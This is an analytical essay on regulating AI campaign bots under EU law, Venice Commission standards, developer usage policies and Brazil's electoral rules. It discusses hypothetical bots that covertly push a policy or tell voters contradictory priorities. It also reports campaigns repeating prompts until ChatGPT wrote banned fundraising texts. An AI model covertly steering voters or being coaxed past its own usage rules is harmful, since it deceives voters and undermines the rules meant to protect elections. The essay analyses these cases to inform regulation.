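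A workable rule is that persuasion, whatever the size of its effect, becomes manipulation when the persuader relies on the voter being unable to assess the message for what it is.

### Applying the tests to four systems

A campaign bot that introduces itself as an AI working for a candidate, makes only accurate claims and changes many minds would not fail any of the four tests, and General Comment 25 protects the freedom to campaign. A system that beats world-champion debaters is arguably not an ordinary participant in public debate, but its advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it supplies. A state that restricted it to protect the voter's freedom would be shielding voters from accurate facts. If the bot's use is unfair to anyone, it is unfair to a rival who cannot afford one, which is a matter of equality of opportunity.

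A bot that tells each voter about a different priority is harder to judge. If the candidate's programme covers both buses and business taxes, the bot can discuss buses with commuters and taxes with shopkeepers, as a good canvasser would. But if it promises tenants rent controls and tells landlords there will be none, one of those promises is a lie.

The awkward case in between is a bot that tells each of thirty groups of voters that its concern is the candidate's top priority. Each message is plausible, but they cannot all be true, and voters cannot find this out because each sees only one conversation. Politicians have always told different audiences different things, but a journalist was often present for at least one of the speeches. Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive in the *Science* experiments, so the harm probably has little to do with overpowering individuals.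 The UN Human Rights Committee treats elections as the way representatives are held accountable for their use of power, and voters cannot hold a winner to thirty top priorities. A reasonable test is whether the campaign could publish all of its bot's messages together without contradicting itself.

The explanatory report to the 2024 Declaration may help these voters somewhat. It includes a right to know, on request, the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them, and a right to object to the processing. It also says that nobody should be subject to a purely automated decision that significantly affects them without a chance to give their views, and it applies this to microtargeting by internet companies. But it is doubtful that receiving a text about buses rather than one about taxes affects someone significantly.

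Voters expect parties to make accurate but one-sided arguments. A leaflet that lists a mayor's successes and omits her failures is advocacy, and a duty of balance would make parties present their opponents' case. Selecting facts becomes manipulative in two cases. The first is when an omission reverses the meaning of a true statement, as when a bot tells voters that the mayor cut property tax last year but not that she doubled it the year before. The second is when the selection comes from a voting guide that presents itself as impartial, because users are less wary of a guide they believe is impartial, and its maker knows it is not.

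The clearest manipulation of the four is an assistant that covertly brings up a policy, like the one in the eight-week field experiment. Its users thought they were getting help with something else and had no reason to treat what they read as advocacy. The defence that the assistant barely changed anyone's opinion is weak under General Comment 25, because the Committee rejected manipulative interference "of any kind" and set no threshold of effect. The AI Act does set a threshold, which is reasonable for a law that carries heavy fines.

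### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans an AI practice only when four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
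4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it. This extension matters for campaign agents because, as the Commission points out in its guidance, a model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn good ratings during training. A vendor that trains its bot on whichever messages win voters over could end up with a bot that manipulates them, even if nobody intended it to.

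The guidance leaves "lawful persuasion" outside the ban. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) summarises this as influence that is transparent and respects individual autonomy, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the example of personalised recommendations from transparent algorithms. Authorities normally judge distortion by asking how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. They may look at the individual instead if the system tailors its approach to each person, which suits a bot whose conversations are all different.

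Most election bots would fall outside the ban because they don't meet its fourth condition, harm. The European Commission's guidance lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a person who changes their vote after a deceptive chat has usually suffered none of these. A wider reading is arguable because the guidance accepts that harm to individuals may combine with broader harm to society and treats the number of people affected as relevant, and because protecting democracy is one of the Act's aims. But the guidance also requires the individual effects to be "material and significant in each case", and it tells authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail, although the guidance does not bind courts.

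The European Partnership for Democracy reached a similar result in *Is election integrity integral to the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) by going through campaign uses one at a time. The only harm it identified from chatbots was financial, if a bot extorted money for a party, and it thought this unlikely. It was more willing to find harm in microtargeting based on voter data, for which there were precedents. In a later paper, *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices under the AI Act*, it criticised the European Commission for giving no concrete election examples.

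The ban would therefore probably cover an agent that impersonates a voter's grandson to persuade her to donate her savings, but probably not one that deceives a million people about a candidate's record.

### Systems that the Act classes as high-risk

The AI Act deals with election persuasion more directly in Annex III, its list of high-risk uses. Providers may sell high-risk systems, but must first meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Point 8(b) covers AI systems that their providers intend to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It exempts systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign.

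The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its purpose, so a bot meant to influence voters is high-risk even if it persuades nobody. The same rule applies whether a party or an advocacy group uses it. Under the guidelines, voting behaviour includes turnout, and point 8(b) also covers local elections and referendums, which gives it a wider reach than Article 3 of Protocol 1. The examples include a chatbot that simulates political dialogue to win support for a candidate or policy, software that optimises the targeting of political advertisements, and applications that match voters with parties.

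| System | Ban in Article 5(1)(a) | High-risk class in point 8(b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate, labelled persuasion bot | Outside, as lawful persuasion | Inside |
| Bot with a different priority for each voter | Outside, unless it deceives people and causes significant harm | Inside |
| Accurate but one-sided bot | Outside in nearly all cases | Inside |
| Assistant that covertly raises a policy | Probably a banned technique, but significant harm is hard to show | Uncertain |

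Point 8(b) puts honest and dishonest bots in the same class because it works like product safety law. The European Commission describes political influence as a legitimate activity and wants the AI systems used for it to be trustworthy. *Caught between grand ambitions and small print*, an analysis of generative AI in elections, suggests that in practice a provider might have to consider whether someone could use its system to discourage people from voting or to mass-produce personalised political messages.

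The covert assistant is the clearest case of manipulation among the four, but it fits the high-risk class worst. The Act determines a system's intended purpose from its provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents, and a company that hides a political instruction from users is unlikely to disclose it there. The draft could still cover the assistant, because it exempts general-purpose chatbots that have sufficient safeguards against influencing elections, which implies that those without safeguards may be high-risk. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* welcomes this reading but finds it hard to spot in the draft, and asks the European Commission to state it as a clear rule. Point 8(b) also requires a link to an election or referendum, so an assistant that promotes basic income when no vote is coming would still fall outside it.

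The exception for back-office tools covers most ordinary campaign software, such as programs that schedule rallies, manage volunteers or predict which past donors will give again. It also covers a tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review and send, like the press officer's chatbot in the first section. A full campaign agent does not qualify just because voters never see its ranking module, since the draft treats linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system and explicitly names agentic systems. Even an agent that only texts a party's supporters the opening hours of their polling station is probably high-risk, because the party wants to raise turnout, whereas an election authority's neutral information bot is not.

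The line is weakest where a person sits between the model and the voter. The draft excludes drafting tools whose output a party reviews and delivers, but it also says that adding human involvement does not change a system's class. If an AI drafts every reply and a volunteer clicks "send" several hundred times an hour, a regulator would have to decide whether the volunteer is actually reviewing the replies. *Intentionality Unlocked* identifies a related gap in voter analysis: the same software can produce neutral research or feed directly into microtargeting. The European Partnership for Democracy wants such software included in the class when it feeds messages to voters.

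Providers can also claim an exemption under Article 6(3) for systems that do minor tasks, such as checking the tone of texts people have already written. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so it probably excludes any texting agent that builds a record of each voter's concerns.

### When the rules apply

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it began to apply only on 2 August 2026. The European Commission noted in a 2026 report that member states were still designating the authorities responsible.

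The high-risk duties were due to start on the same day in August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties for systems in Annex III will now start on 2 December 2027. The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market, which could benefit vendors that launch before then. The European Commission planned to finish its classification guidelines by the end of 2026, so providers should have about a year to work out whether their bots are high-risk. France is due to elect a president in spring 2027, and campaigns there will be able to use persuasion bots whose providers don't yet have to meet any of the high-risk duties.

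## Equality of opportunity between parties and candidates

A campaign bot that deceives no voters can still give its campaign an unfair advantage over a rival without one. European election standards address this under equality of opportunity, the principle that parties and candidates should compete under fair conditions, including access to the media and limits on the advantage of money. The Venice Commission wrote the principle for airtime, meeting halls and public funds, which states distribute or regulate. But private companies own most of the strongest AI models and decide who may use them in a campaign and for what.

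### Guideline I.2.3 of the Code

The Code states the principle in guideline I.2.3, which has five points:

- Point a guarantees equality of opportunity to parties and candidates alike. It requires state authorities to be neutral, in particular towards the election campaign, media coverage (above all by publicly owned media) and the public funding of parties and campaigns.
- Point b allows equality to be strict or proportional, depending on the subject. Strict equality ignores a party's current strength in parliament or among voters, while proportional equality follows election results. The principle applies in particular to radio and television airtime, public funds and other forms of backing.
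- Point c calls for laws, consistent with freedom of expression, that give everyone standing in an election a minimum of access to privately owned audiovisual media, for campaigning and for advertising.
- Point d requires transparent funding of parties, candidates and campaigns.
- Point e accepts that equality of opportunity can in certain cases justify limits on party spending, especially on advertising.

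The Code's explanatory report requires strict equality for public facilities such as billposting sites, postal services and meeting rooms. For airtime and public money, states may use strict equality, proportional equality or a mix of the two. A new party with no seats should therefore be able to use the town hall on the same terms as the governing party, but may get less time on public television.

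Point a requires public authorities to be neutral. Point c applies to private businesses only through legislation, so a commercial broadcaster has no duty to candidates under the Code until parliament passes a law.

### What the 2024 Declaration adds

Paragraph 9 of the Venice Commission's 2024 Declaration extends equality of opportunity to the use of AI in campaigns and to the services of internet intermediaries, the companies that connect people with each other and with content online. Paragraph 10 calls for laws that give parties and candidates minimum access to those services and to privately owned online media. A footnote to the explanatory report counts chatbots and other generative AI among the intermediaries, which puts OpenAI in the same class as companies that run search engines or social networks.

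Paragraph 44 of the explanatory report, unlike the Declaration itself, extends the idea of minimum access to the "digital tools and artificial intelligence technologies" with which parties and candidates manage their campaigns. The Commission reasoned by analogy with the Code's rule on private broadcasters. A commentary on an advisory text is a weak basis for a right, but no other election standard seems to come as close to giving candidates a claim to AI access.

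The Commission did not define the minimum. It could mean that a developer that serves one contestant must serve the others on the same terms. More ambitiously, it could mean that the state must make sure every contestant has a usable tool, and pay for it if necessary. Strict equality would suit the first reading, because a model can serve a new party without reducing its service to existing ones, whereas a television channel has limited airtime. If the state paid for the tools, it could reasonably divide the money according to votes, as many states already do with party funding.

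In paragraph 45, the Commission wants rules to stop intermediaries' AI from favouring some parties or candidates over others, backed by independent and continuing audits of the AI algorithms "used in electoral campaigns". Read literally, that phrase includes a campaign's own bot, which an auditor could check for accuracy but not for neutrality, because the bot exists to favour one candidate.

The idea of minimum access to AI is not yet widespread. The Venice Commission's later *Report on freedom of expression, prohibition of hate speech* identifies the digital principles that aim at a level playing field. They cover the removal of unlawful content, regular review of the rules on political advertising and intermediaries, international and public-private cooperation, and self-regulation. None concerns a candidate's access to AI tools.

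### The argument that unequal access breaches the principle

The case against unequal access has five premises:

1. The state must secure an equal opportunity to campaign for all parties and candidates.
2. That opportunity includes the use of AI in campaigning.
3. A strong conversational model gives the campaign that uses it a real advantage.
4. Access to strong models is unequal, for reasons unrelated to a contestant's support among voters.
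5. The state can correct the inequality without doing greater harm to political competition or free speech.

If all five hold, a state that does nothing is failing in its duty.

In Europe, the Code and paragraph 9 of the Declaration support the first two premises, but both are advisory. For the United States, the only support is its Copenhagen commitments on equal treatment and media access.

The experiments support the claim of an advantage, but a texting campaign would probably win over too few voters to change the result unless the race was close.

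Unequal access is hard to show because the models themselves are cheap. According to a Washington Post analysis of campaign finance disclosures, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), the largest political customer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was the Republican National Committee, which had paid it roughly $9,700. Almost any serious candidate for Congress could afford that. The expensive parts are the voter file, the texting and the people who know how to connect them to a model.

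Investment in that surrounding technology differs between the parties. *AI and the Future of American Politics*, published on Schneier on Security, reports that Startup Caucus, which backs Republican campaign technology, had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022. But private donors and investors made those choices. The Democratic National Committee also chose to bar its own staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, and a party has little basis for claiming unequal opportunity when it declines a tool.

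Developers' own rules are therefore the main remaining source of unequal access that contestants cannot control. The argument is strongest when a company with a leading model bars some contestants from using it while others keep their access.

### Cheap tools, rival bots and private companies

Some people expect AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor campaigns. In Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections*, the conservative organiser Mark Meckler argues that a candidate who learns to use AI can make a commercial as good as that of a rival with $50 million. He predicts a wave of primary wins by candidates without big funding. This is one organiser's forecast, but the low price of the models and the strong performance of a small open-source model in the *Science* experiments support it.

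But producing messages is only part of the cost of a campaign. A campaign that can pay to text a million people will have about ten times as many conversations as one that can pay to text 100,000. If AI makes each conversation more persuasive, it makes the larger texting budget worth more. The same Davis Vanguard article reports that only one of 20 candidates who received AI-linked funding lost in the Texas and North Carolina primaries. Donors tend to back likely winners, so this does not prove that the money won those races, but it doesn't suggest that money has stopped mattering. Cheap AI probably helps a poorly funded candidate who would otherwise have no campaign, but helps much less against a well-funded opponent who uses it too.

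Another objection is that rival campaigns' bots may cancel each other out, though no experiment has tested this. Even if they do, this supports equal access, since both campaigns would need a bot. The objection also fits a two-party race better than most European elections. A small party without a bot would face those of all its larger competitors, and its voters would hear fluent arguments for leaving it from several bots, with no bot making the case for staying.

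Equality of opportunity binds states, so a candidate whom OpenAI refuses as a customer cannot invoke the Code or Article 3 of Protocol 1 against the company. But paragraph 12 of the Declaration gives the state a duty to prevent inequality in media coverage, in a part whose heading refers to the "co-responsibility of private actors". States already meet a similar duty by regulating private broadcasters, and could regulate AI developers in the same way. The European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court would probably disagree on whether such a law respects the developer's own freedom of expression.

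### Developers as gatekeepers

The Venice Commission observed in its explanatory report that professional journalists no longer act as gatekeepers of information online. AI developers now do part of that job, because their usage rules determine which kinds of messages a campaign can mass-produce with their models.

OpenAI has one of the strictest policies. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban applies to every user, including people with no link to a campaign, and covers individualised messages even if a person reviews each one before it is sent. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, by contrast, exclude drafting tools if party staff review and deliver the output. OpenAI says its ban is meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt. *Election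 information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) shows that this ban and a ban on political advertisements in ChatGPT were still in place two weeks before the midterms.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that it would end its general ban on campaign and lobbying content. Users had said the ban was getting in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 the company would prohibit uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or involve "voter and campaign targeting". In its election tests of April 2026, it counted a request to create campaign content as legitimate and expected its models to help.

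| Campaign use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal research, planning and budgets | Allowed | Allowed |
| Draft of a speech that a candidate will give | Allowed | Allowed |
| Texts and emails to voters at scale | Banned, even with human review | No general ban, but the sender must not deceive voters or hide that automated messages come from AI |
| Public campaign chatbot that says it is an AI | Banned | No general ban |
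| Choosing which voter gets which message | Banned | Restricted under the 2025 announcement, but not mentioned in the policy's section on democratic processes in November 2026 |
| Bot that poses as a human | Banned | Banned |

The Anthropic column is based on the 2025 announcement and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* as it stood in late November 2026. A texting agent of the kind Convos sells would break OpenAI's rules outright, but could probably run on Claude if it disclosed that it was an AI and stayed truthful.

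Paragraph 44 of the explanatory report refers to AI with which contestants *manage* their campaigns. OpenAI permits almost exactly that, including budgets, logistics, polling summaries and staff memos, so on a literal reading its ban on campaign messaging would leave minimum access intact. But the Venice Commission gave no sign that it chose the word "manage" to separate management from persuasion, and the distinction would mainly benefit OpenAI, not candidates who want help with their texts.

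### Obedient campaigns and the others

Both companies' rules are neutral between parties as written, but their effects depend on who obeys them and how consistently each company enforces them. The Washington Post's findings on both points are unfavorable to OpenAI.

The newspaper found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription in the 2026 election cycle, along with around 30 PACs and parties. A subscription breaks no rule, since OpenAI allows internal work. Only two of the 39 candidates said in their filings that they had used it for advertising. Political consultants told the newspaper that the disclosures understate how many candidates use such tools to write to voters. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson said that "no one is going to go around saying, 'I'm using AI.'" The consultants' claim is plausible, because voters trust a message less when they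 know that AI wrote it.

The Post also tested the rules. In late July and early August 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. In early September, it refused the same request. It also wrote an email soliciting donations for a named candidate, then refused the identical prompt later that day.

Suppose two candidates for the same seat both pay for ChatGPT. One follows the policy and writes her fundraising emails herself, while the other repeats the request until the chatbot writes them. The rule applies to both but disadvantages only the candidate who follows it. Katie Harbath, a former Meta executive who runs the consultancy Anchor Change, told the Post that not using AI in voter-facing material can be "a huge disadvantage". That may be an overstatement, since the effects on votes are likely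 small, but saving time on drafting is still a benefit.

A campaign can also switch to another model, as one super PAC (a PAC that may raise unlimited money but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate) planned to do in January 2024. The start-up Delphi had built it a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate. The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* reports that OpenAI cut Delphi off and that the super PAC intended to try again with an open-source model. Nobody can withdraw a model that a campaign runs on its own computers, but running one takes technical staff. Consultants also told the Post that they expected campaigns to leave more AI-generated material to super PACs closer to election day, as they already do with negative advertisements. Both options are easier for candidates with money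 or rich allies, so a developer's ban could hurt the small campaigns that Meckler expects AI to help.

For equality of opportunity, a ban that a company enforces only sometimes is worse than either a firm ban or none. This does not undercut OpenAI's reasons for having a ban, which concern voters more than rival candidates. One modest step would be for a regulator to require developers to apply their campaign rules to all contestants alike and publish any exceptions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) reserve the right to exempt chosen partners from some restrictions case by case. The published example concerns national security and law enforcement, but an exemption for one party's vendor would be the kind of unequal access the Commission had in mind.

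The companies that set the rules for using AI systems also have a stake in election results. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and a few executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors, ahead of the midterms. Nobody has shown that a developer bent its usage rules to help a candidate it favored. Still, the developers' position resembles that of a television network that funds candidates while deciding which of them can buy airtime, which would worry election regulators.

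Fear of political retaliation gives developers a reason to avoid looking partisan. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* notes that Mark Zuckerberg and his wife made a politically neutral donation to election infrastructure in 2020, and that Donald Trump later threatened him with jail. Such fear may keep a company neutral, but it may also lead the company to favour whoever is in power, which equality of opportunity is meant to prevent.

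### Assistants that say whom to vote for

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do not work for any campaign, but an assistant that kept recommending the same party would give that party an advantage its rivals could not buy. Few people ask for a recommendation, but those who do are probably easier to influence than most voters.

Evidence of a tilt does not all point in one direction. Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers. In more than half of the tests, the chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first. Parties nearer the centre rarely came first, a disadvantage that a test for left-wing or right-wing bias could easily miss. The *Nature* experiments found a different tilt, with right-wing bots making more inaccurate claims. This would affect a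 right-wing campaign that rents a model, because its bot would make more mistakes in the candidate's name.

Developers measure political bias in their own models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% and 96% for two Claude models on a test of whether they engage equally well with prompts from across the political spectrum. A model that wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the opposing one would score badly. Anthropic published its method and data, so others can repeat the test. But a model could score well and still name the same party whenever someone asked how to vote, which is what matters most to candidates. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as objective by default and says it evaluates political bias itself, but its election statement gives no figures.

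### Brazil's rule

Brazil has gone further than asking for neutrality. Its electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, writes the detailed rules for each election, and on 2 March 2026 it unanimously amended those on campaign advertising. The court's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) adds paragraph 1º-C to article 28, which restricts internet companies that offer AI systems "even if the user asks" (in translation). Item I bars them from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates, campaigns, parties or coalitions. Item II bars them from giving opinions, stating an electoral preference, recommending a vote, or favouring or disfavouring anyone politically, directly or indirectly, including through automated answers. Two further items cover sexual images of candidates and advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

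Justice Nunes Marques, who drafted the amendment, explained the ban on recommendations as a way to keep algorithms from interfering in the voter's decision. His reason concerns the voter's freedom, but the ban also serves equality between parties because it bars assistants from recommending one party more often than others.

Item II is very broad. An accurate answer about a candidate's criminal conviction disfavours that candidate, at least indirectly. An assistant that compared a voter's priorities with party programmes and listed the closest matches would be ranking parties, even if it did so fairly. Read literally, the paragraph might also cover a campaign vendor whose bot recommends the vendor's client. The court probably had general assistants in mind, because the same rules let campaigns use labelled AI-generated content in their advertising.

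Compliance was poor at first. Six months before the October election, chatbots were still answering questions about the best candidate, according to an AFP report in The Star, *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). The resolution also requires internet companies to write compliance plans with measurable indicators and deadlines. In July, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Portaria nº 463* (2026) set the terms for those plans and listed generative AI and chatbots among the services they must cover.

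### Whether a broadcaster's duty of balance fits

Many countries require broadcasters to treat candidates fairly during a campaign, and lawmakers may want to extend this duty to AI assistants. The duty has two parts, which would apply differently to assistants.

Equality of opportunity is partly about access. In the United States, a broadcaster that lets one candidate use its station must generally offer the other candidates for the same office an equal opportunity. An AI developer could easily follow the same rule. If it let one campaign run a persuasion bot on its model, it would have to let rival campaigns do so on the same terms, though it could also refuse them all.

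The other part concerns content and depends on features that assistants lack. Everyone who watches a debate sees the same programme, and a regulator can count the minutes, whereas an assistant gives each user a different answer in private. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), which the Venice Commission cites, the European Court of Human Rights accepted stricter rules for broadcasting partly because online information did not have the same simultaneous impact and people chose what to look at. Assistant users also choose, but they get one confident answer instead of a page of competing links, so the Court's reasoning fits assistants less well than it fitted the web of 2013.

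A duty to balance every answer would also defeat the purpose of many requests. A student who asks for the best case for a wealth tax does not want half of it to argue against one. A better equivalent is to treat users symmetrically, so that a person who asks for the case against the tax gets one that is just as accurate and well argued. Regulators could test this by sampling. *Boca de IA* (2026), a study by the Brazilian technology institute ITS Rio, asked AI systems whom to vote for, first in March 2026, before the electoral court's rule took effect, and again in May. Repeating such tests is about the simplest form the audits in paragraph 45 could take, and it requires no access to the company's code.

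Symmetry does not settle which parties an assistant should mention. A model trained on web text will have the most information about the parties that the press covers most. The result resembles proportional equality, but based on press coverage instead of votes, and a new party may not appear. Strict equality is easy to meet on factual questions such as who is standing, because official candidate lists exist. OpenAI already takes its information on registration and polling places from Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles it with election officials, and could handle candidate lists in the same way. But an assistant asked to compare the parties' tax plans in a country where twenty are standing has to select among them. The Code would let a state choose proportional equality there, as it does for airtime, provided that the smaller parties still got a minimum.

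## When an AI conversation counts as political advertising

A voter can usually find out who paid for a campaign message only if the law treats the message as an advertisement. Lawmakers wrote most transparency duties for posters, broadcasts and paid posts, which show everyone the same words, whereas an AI agent that texts voters writes something different to each person. The most detailed of these laws, the EU Political Advertising Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2024/900*, 2024), has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Its definition of political advertising covers nearly everything a campaign's bot writes, but most of its duties bind only providers of advertising services, so a campaign can avoid many of them by running the bot itself.

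### The definition in Article 3

A communication is political advertising under Article 3 if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone prepares, places, promotes, publishes, delivers or disseminates a message, by any means.
2. They normally do this for remuneration, through in-house activities, or as part of a political advertising campaign, meaning a series of linked advertisements under one contract.
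3. The message comes from a political actor or someone acting for one, or else it is "liable and designed to influence" a vote or a legislative or regulatory process.

Political actors include parties, candidates, elected office-holders, members of governments and campaign organisations. The European Commission's *Orientaciones destinadas a apoyar la aplicación del Reglamento (UE) 2024/900*, the Spanish text of its final guidelines of 8 October 2025, confirms that a political actor's message counts as political advertising even if nobody designed it to influence a vote. The guidelines do not bind courts, but national authorities will probably follow them.

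A political actor's message is exempt if it is purely private or purely commercial. This depends mainly on the message's content and purpose, so using a private channel is not enough. A candidate's text about pensions is not private even if she sends it to one person, unlike a text about her daughter's wedding. The Regulation also exempts official information on how to vote, opinions expressed in a personal capacity, and editorial content in the media unless a third party pays for it.

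A message from anyone else, such as a charity or a company, counts as political advertising only if it is designed to influence the vote or the law. Authorities may consider its content, timing, audience and sponsor, but they may not infer that design solely from the message's effect, so a chatbot that changes many votes by accident does not qualify.

### What the vendor of a texting bot has to do

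If a candidate in the French presidential election of spring 2027 hires an American vendor to text voters, the candidate is the sponsor. The vendor is a provider of political advertising services and, because it sends the messages, also a political advertising publisher, the role with the most duties. The Regulation applies to the American vendor because it covers advertising directed at EU citizens from anywhere. If the vendor has no EU establishment, it must appoint a legal representative in the EU. The transparency rules cover the texts because they exempt messaging services and telephone calls only where no political advertising service is involved.

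The vendor and the candidate then have six things to deal with:

1. The vendor must ask the candidate to declare whether the service is political advertising and whether she may sponsor it. She is responsible for the answer. The vendor must have obvious errors corrected but need not investigate.
2. Each advertisement needs a prominent label stating that it is a political advertisement, who sponsors it, which election it concerns and whether the campaign used targeting. The label must also contain or point to a transparency notice.
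3. The notice gives the sponsor's contact details, the dates, the sums paid for the advertisement and where relevant the whole campaign, and how the publisher calculated them. It also says whether the money was public or private and whether it came from inside the EU.
4. Online advertisements and their notices must go into a public European repository within 72 hours of first publication and stay there for seven years after the last. Very large platforms keep their own archives and connect them to the repository.
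5. The vendor must keep records of its services, its invoices, the origin of the money and the sponsor's identity, also for seven years. Journalists, researchers, election observers, civil society groups and rival parties may ask for them.
6. In the last three months before the vote, the vendor may work only for EU citizens, for permanent residents with a right to vote in that election, and for organisations established in the EU that no foreign person or company ultimately owns or controls.

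Fines for breaking these rules can reach 6% of annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. In the last month before an election, large publishers must also deal with complaints about an advertisement within 48 hours.

Most of this suits a texting vendor well enough, because there is a contract, a price and a client. The label is harder to fit, since it could easily be longer than the one-sentence opener Convos recommends. The Regulation requires labels adapted to the medium, so a short tag and a link would probably be enough. The label doesn't have to tell the voter that a machine wrote the message, because other laws cover that.

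### Targeting and the voter's own replies

The targeting rules in Articles 18 and 19 have a wider reach than the label. Targeting, as the European Union defines it, means using personal data to address a political advertisement only to particular people, or to exclude them. In online political advertising it is lawful under three conditions:

- The controller, meaning the organisation that decides how and why to use the data, collected the data from the person concerned.
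- That person gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The controller does not profile people using special categories of data, such as political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

The ban on profiling applies even if the person consents. It also applies when a controller infers someone's politics from ordinary data, such as the pages they visit, whether or not the inference is correct.

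Article 19 also requires the controller to publish its targeting policy and the results of a yearly risk assessment. The controller must tell recipients which groups it targeted, what kinds of data it used, and whether an AI system helped to target or deliver the advertisement. Under these rules, it does not have to tell a voter that she is talking to an AI system.

These rules are much stricter than the 2024 Declaration, under which a campaign that uses a lawfully obtained voter file is not clearly at fault. A file bought from a data broker fails the first condition. A campaign agent that ranks voters by how winnable they seem and drops those who seem unwinnable is estimating their political opinions, so it could not lawfully work that way online in the EU even if every voter had agreed.

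The Regulation does not define "online". Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, mention platforms, websites, mobile applications and other digital interfaces. A conversation on WhatsApp is surely online, but it is arguable whether an ordinary text message over the telephone network is. If text messages count as offline, neither the targeting rules nor the repository covers the type of bot that American campaigns use most visibly. The European Commission left targeting to separate guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, and those guidelines would be the natural place to settle this.

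Suppose a nurse answers the first message by saying that she worries about hospital waiting times, and the bot tells her about the candidate's health policy. The definition of targeting is better read as being about who gets a message, so the bot's reply would not count. The nurse chose the subject herself and would expect an answer on it. Read literally, the definition would cover the reply, because the bot used her personal data to write a message that only she receives. But it would then also cover a volunteer who answers an email, and no campaign could respond to a question without first collecting a consent form.

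Article 18, however, exempts a party's communications to its members and subscribers only if the party does not use personal data to select the recipients further "and the messages they receive". Lawmakers evidently thought that tailoring the content could matter as well as choosing the audience. The exemption covers a newsletter that is the same for everybody, but it may not cover a members' chatbot that steers each person towards a favourite topic.

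The end of the conversation is a sensible boundary between conversing and targeting. A campaign's bot can respond to what a nurse has just said without targeting her. If the campaign stores "worried about hospitals" and uses it to decide whether to text her next week, or which text to send, it is targeting her and needs her explicit consent. If the stored note says that she leans towards the rival candidate, it records a political opinion, and using it to sort voters for further messages is forbidden outright.

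### Four systems under the definition

| System | Political advertising? | Label, notice and repository | Targeting rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A vendor's texting bot | Yes | Yes, though the repository takes only online advertisements | Yes, if online |
| A party's own bot on an open-weight model | Yes | No | Yes, if online and the party targets |
| An unpaid supporter's own bot | Probably not | No | Probably not |
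| A general assistant answering a voter's question | No | No | No |

The rules are harder to apply to the companies that help run the vendor's bot than to the vendor itself. Providers of "purely ancillary" services have no duties. The European Commission gives website security and photography as possible examples. To judge whether a service is ancillary, it asks how much influence the provider has on the advertising, whether it follows set instructions, and whether it specialises in political work. The developer of the underlying language model sells a general service and may not know what a client is doing with it, which suggests an ancillary role. But its model writes every word the voter reads, which gives it an influence that a printer doesn't have. A developer that tuned a model to persuade voters would struggle to argue that its service was ancillary.

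An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. If a party's own staff run one as a chatbot, that is an in-house activity, and the bot's messages are political advertising because they come from a political actor. However, the party does not owe voters a label or a notice, because no one is providing a service.

The definition of political advertising is hard to apply to a bot run by an individual supporter. A retired engineer, for example, might set up a model at home to argue for his party with several thousand strangers on social media. Under the guidelines, volunteering is normally unpaid and so is not a service, and in-house activity is something that organisations and associations do, so a lone individual falls into neither category. He may also say that he is expressing an opinion in a personal capacity, although under the recitals that claim is weaker if the message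 goes to an indefinite number of people or the speaker is generally active in campaigning. The recitals do not cover the case of a person who sends out thousands of arguments he has never read.

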